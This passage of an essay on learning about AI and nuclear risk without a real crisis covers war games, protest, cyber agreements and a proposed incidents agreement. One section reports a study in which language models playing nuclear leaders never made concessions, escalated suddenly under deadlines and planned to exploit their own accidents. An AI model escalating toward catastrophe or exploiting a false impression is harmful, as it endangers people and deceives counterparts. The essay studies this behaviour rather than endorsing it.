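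The moratorium collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, but McDonnell thinks that what the two sides had learned from it helped shape the limited test ban treaty of 1963. They learned from their own experience rather than vicariously, but with far less danger than in a crisis. Failed talks on AI might be useful in the same way, as long as someone keeps a record of why they failed.

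Specialists also need a way to get leaders to listen. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, suggests that public protest can help. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s did not win a freeze, but it pushed the Reagan administration into arms talks earlier than planned. Officials then had to write briefing papers and hold meetings, which gave leaders more occasions to think about nuclear war, though Knopf only speculates that this affected their thinking. He found that protest had little influence on the details of negotiations.

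Public campaigning about AI would work mainly in the United States, where campaigners can press Congress and attract news coverage. Chinese campaigners have no comparable freedom to challenge their government. Expert exchange already reaches both countries, since Chinese and Western scientists work together on AI safety reports, but we know much less about whether it changes what either president believes.

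### A war game with the real defence secretary

A simulation can put the decision-makers themselves under pressure. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College, describes Proud Prophet, an American game held in 1983. The economist Thomas Schelling had wanted to run a superpower crisis game under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Two decades later, Schelling persuaded Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, to run one.

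Several hundred people took part in the game, which began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days. The American side used real war plans, and the team playing the Soviet Union used Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions. Stand-ins took their places so that the other players would not behave differently and the Soviets would not learn of the two men's involvement.

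The game opened with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces and their allies then invaded West Germany. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and both sides moved on to larger ones. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. By the end, Weinberger had ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game's death toll was half a billion.

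According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey immediately abandoned several strategies, including launching missiles on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early in a war. They had assumed that Moscow would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, and the game made them doubt it. This change of mind fits Levy's definition of learning, and it happened without anyone being in danger. The evidence is limited, because the official report on the game remains heavily censored and much of the story comes from people who helped run the game.

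The lesson also did not spread far. Until the end of the Cold War, NATO kept its doctrine of flexible response, which allowed it to use nuclear weapons first. Moscow learned nothing from the game because Washington kept it secret. The official report found that signals that seem clear to the sender are hard for the other side to read. But that November, most American analysts still did not see that Able Archer might look threatening to Moscow.

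The game was also limited because its Soviet players were Americans, who could show Weinberger only how Americans thought Moscow would behave. Their massive retaliation may have been realistic, but the game couldn't prove it. It could still expose a plan that depended on the enemy's cooperation.

### Practising for an AI crisis

Designers of games about AI face a further problem because they have to invent the technology as well as the enemy. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and when to cooperate. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. They found that races between the players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

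These findings are plausible, but they rest on the organisers' observations, and the organisers also decided how AI would advance and what could go wrong. The players may learn something useful from the game about how quickly mistrust builds, but not whether a real superintelligent system would be hard to control.

An exercise with both American and Chinese officials would do more for shared learning. Neither government would bring its real war plans, and each would suspect the other of using the exercise to collect intelligence. They could therefore start with something smaller, such as a drill for the new incident channel. One side would report an imaginary AI agent loose in a hospital's computers, and the other would have to find someone with the authority to respond. Even if nobody changed their mind about AI, both governments would find out whether the channel worked before they needed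 it.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can now run crisis games without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

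On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended move and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the rules sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

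In more than 600 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position. AI Frontiers noted nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, but the models usually stopped short of all-out war and deliberately chose it only once.

The rules explain part of this result. A side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and it won outright if it gained enough. One side's gain was always the other's loss. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with a trade that suited both, but such a trade had no value in Payne's game. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models would refuse a good compromise. Still, none of them offered even a token concession to slow a nuclear war, which is worrying.

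Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it had shown restraint for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne notes that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so he can't completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

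The study's most direct lesson for leaders is that an AI adviser that is cautious in a calm test may give different advice under a deadline, so a government should test it in both conditions. Leaders could also learn that in any crisis, a rival's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do once it thinks it is about to lose everything. Historians could have said this already, but a game makes it easy to vary one condition and see what happens.

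The study can't show how human leaders would behave. Payne suggests the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions, and companies have since replaced all three models.

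The accidents raise a problem for the incident channel, because learning from crises secondhand can increase suspicion as well as caution. After their own accident made them look reckless, some models generated plans to exploit that impression. A human government might be tempted to do the same, or suspect its rival of doing so. A Chinese official who had read Payne's results might reasonably be slower to believe an American warning about an escaped agent.

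### What happened to the nuclear lessons for cyberspace

Governments have already tried to apply nuclear lessons to cyberspace. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) expected learning about cyberspace to be uneven and often to depend on major events, as it had in the Cold War. He advised rivals to start by cooperating against threats from third parties, where both could gain, much as Washington and Moscow had against the spread of nuclear weapons.

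Some of this advice has held up fairly well. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to pass warnings about cyber incidents through their existing nuclear risk reduction centres. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against cybercrime, showing that rivals could agree on rules against criminals while they were still hacking each other.

Limits on the rivals themselves have worked less well. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese break-ins had fallen, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Beijing may have cut back in response to American pressure and its own military reforms, without coming to believe such theft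 was wrong or dangerous.

Nye himself later warned, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016), that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misleading, because nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, while nobody expects to prevent every cyberattack. Better defences can still discourage some cyberattacks, as can the prospect that the damage would also hurt the attacker. This suggests that procedures, such as a duty to warn, carry over to a new technology more easily than theories of deterrence do.

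Rivals cannot assume that agreement will come with time. Project Syndicate's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* estimates that cooperation on cyberspace is about two decades along and compares it with the nuclear record. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear energy because it would have locked in Soviet inferiority, and the first arms control agreement came only after the Cuban missile crisis. Beijing could object to American proposals on AI for the same reason, and Washington can learn this from the 1946 rejection without waiting for Beijing to refuse.

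### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Rules agreed in advance require the least imagination, because officers can follow a procedure without having felt the danger it is meant to prevent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those already deployed, and warn each other about accidents. The agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

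Suppose an American drone boat misreads its surroundings and steers into a Chinese formation. Under such an agreement, the American navy would report the fault at once, and officers from both countries would discuss it at their next meeting. Of the substitutes for a crisis, this one most clearly involves both rivals from the start. It would probably change few beliefs at first, though regular meetings might change more over time. Naval officers would also learn from it much sooner than presidents would.

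According to the proposal, the original naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and the new one would work best in peacetime. Each government would also worry that sharing information would reveal its weaknesses or help its rival build better weapons. Technology that improves safety without improving performance, such as the coded locks on nuclear weapons, would be the easiest to share, but nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

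Autonomy is also much harder to observe than a gun pointed at a ship. A Chinese captain watching a drone boat approach can't see whether software or a sailor on shore is steering it, so if the American navy blamed a software error, he would have to take its word.
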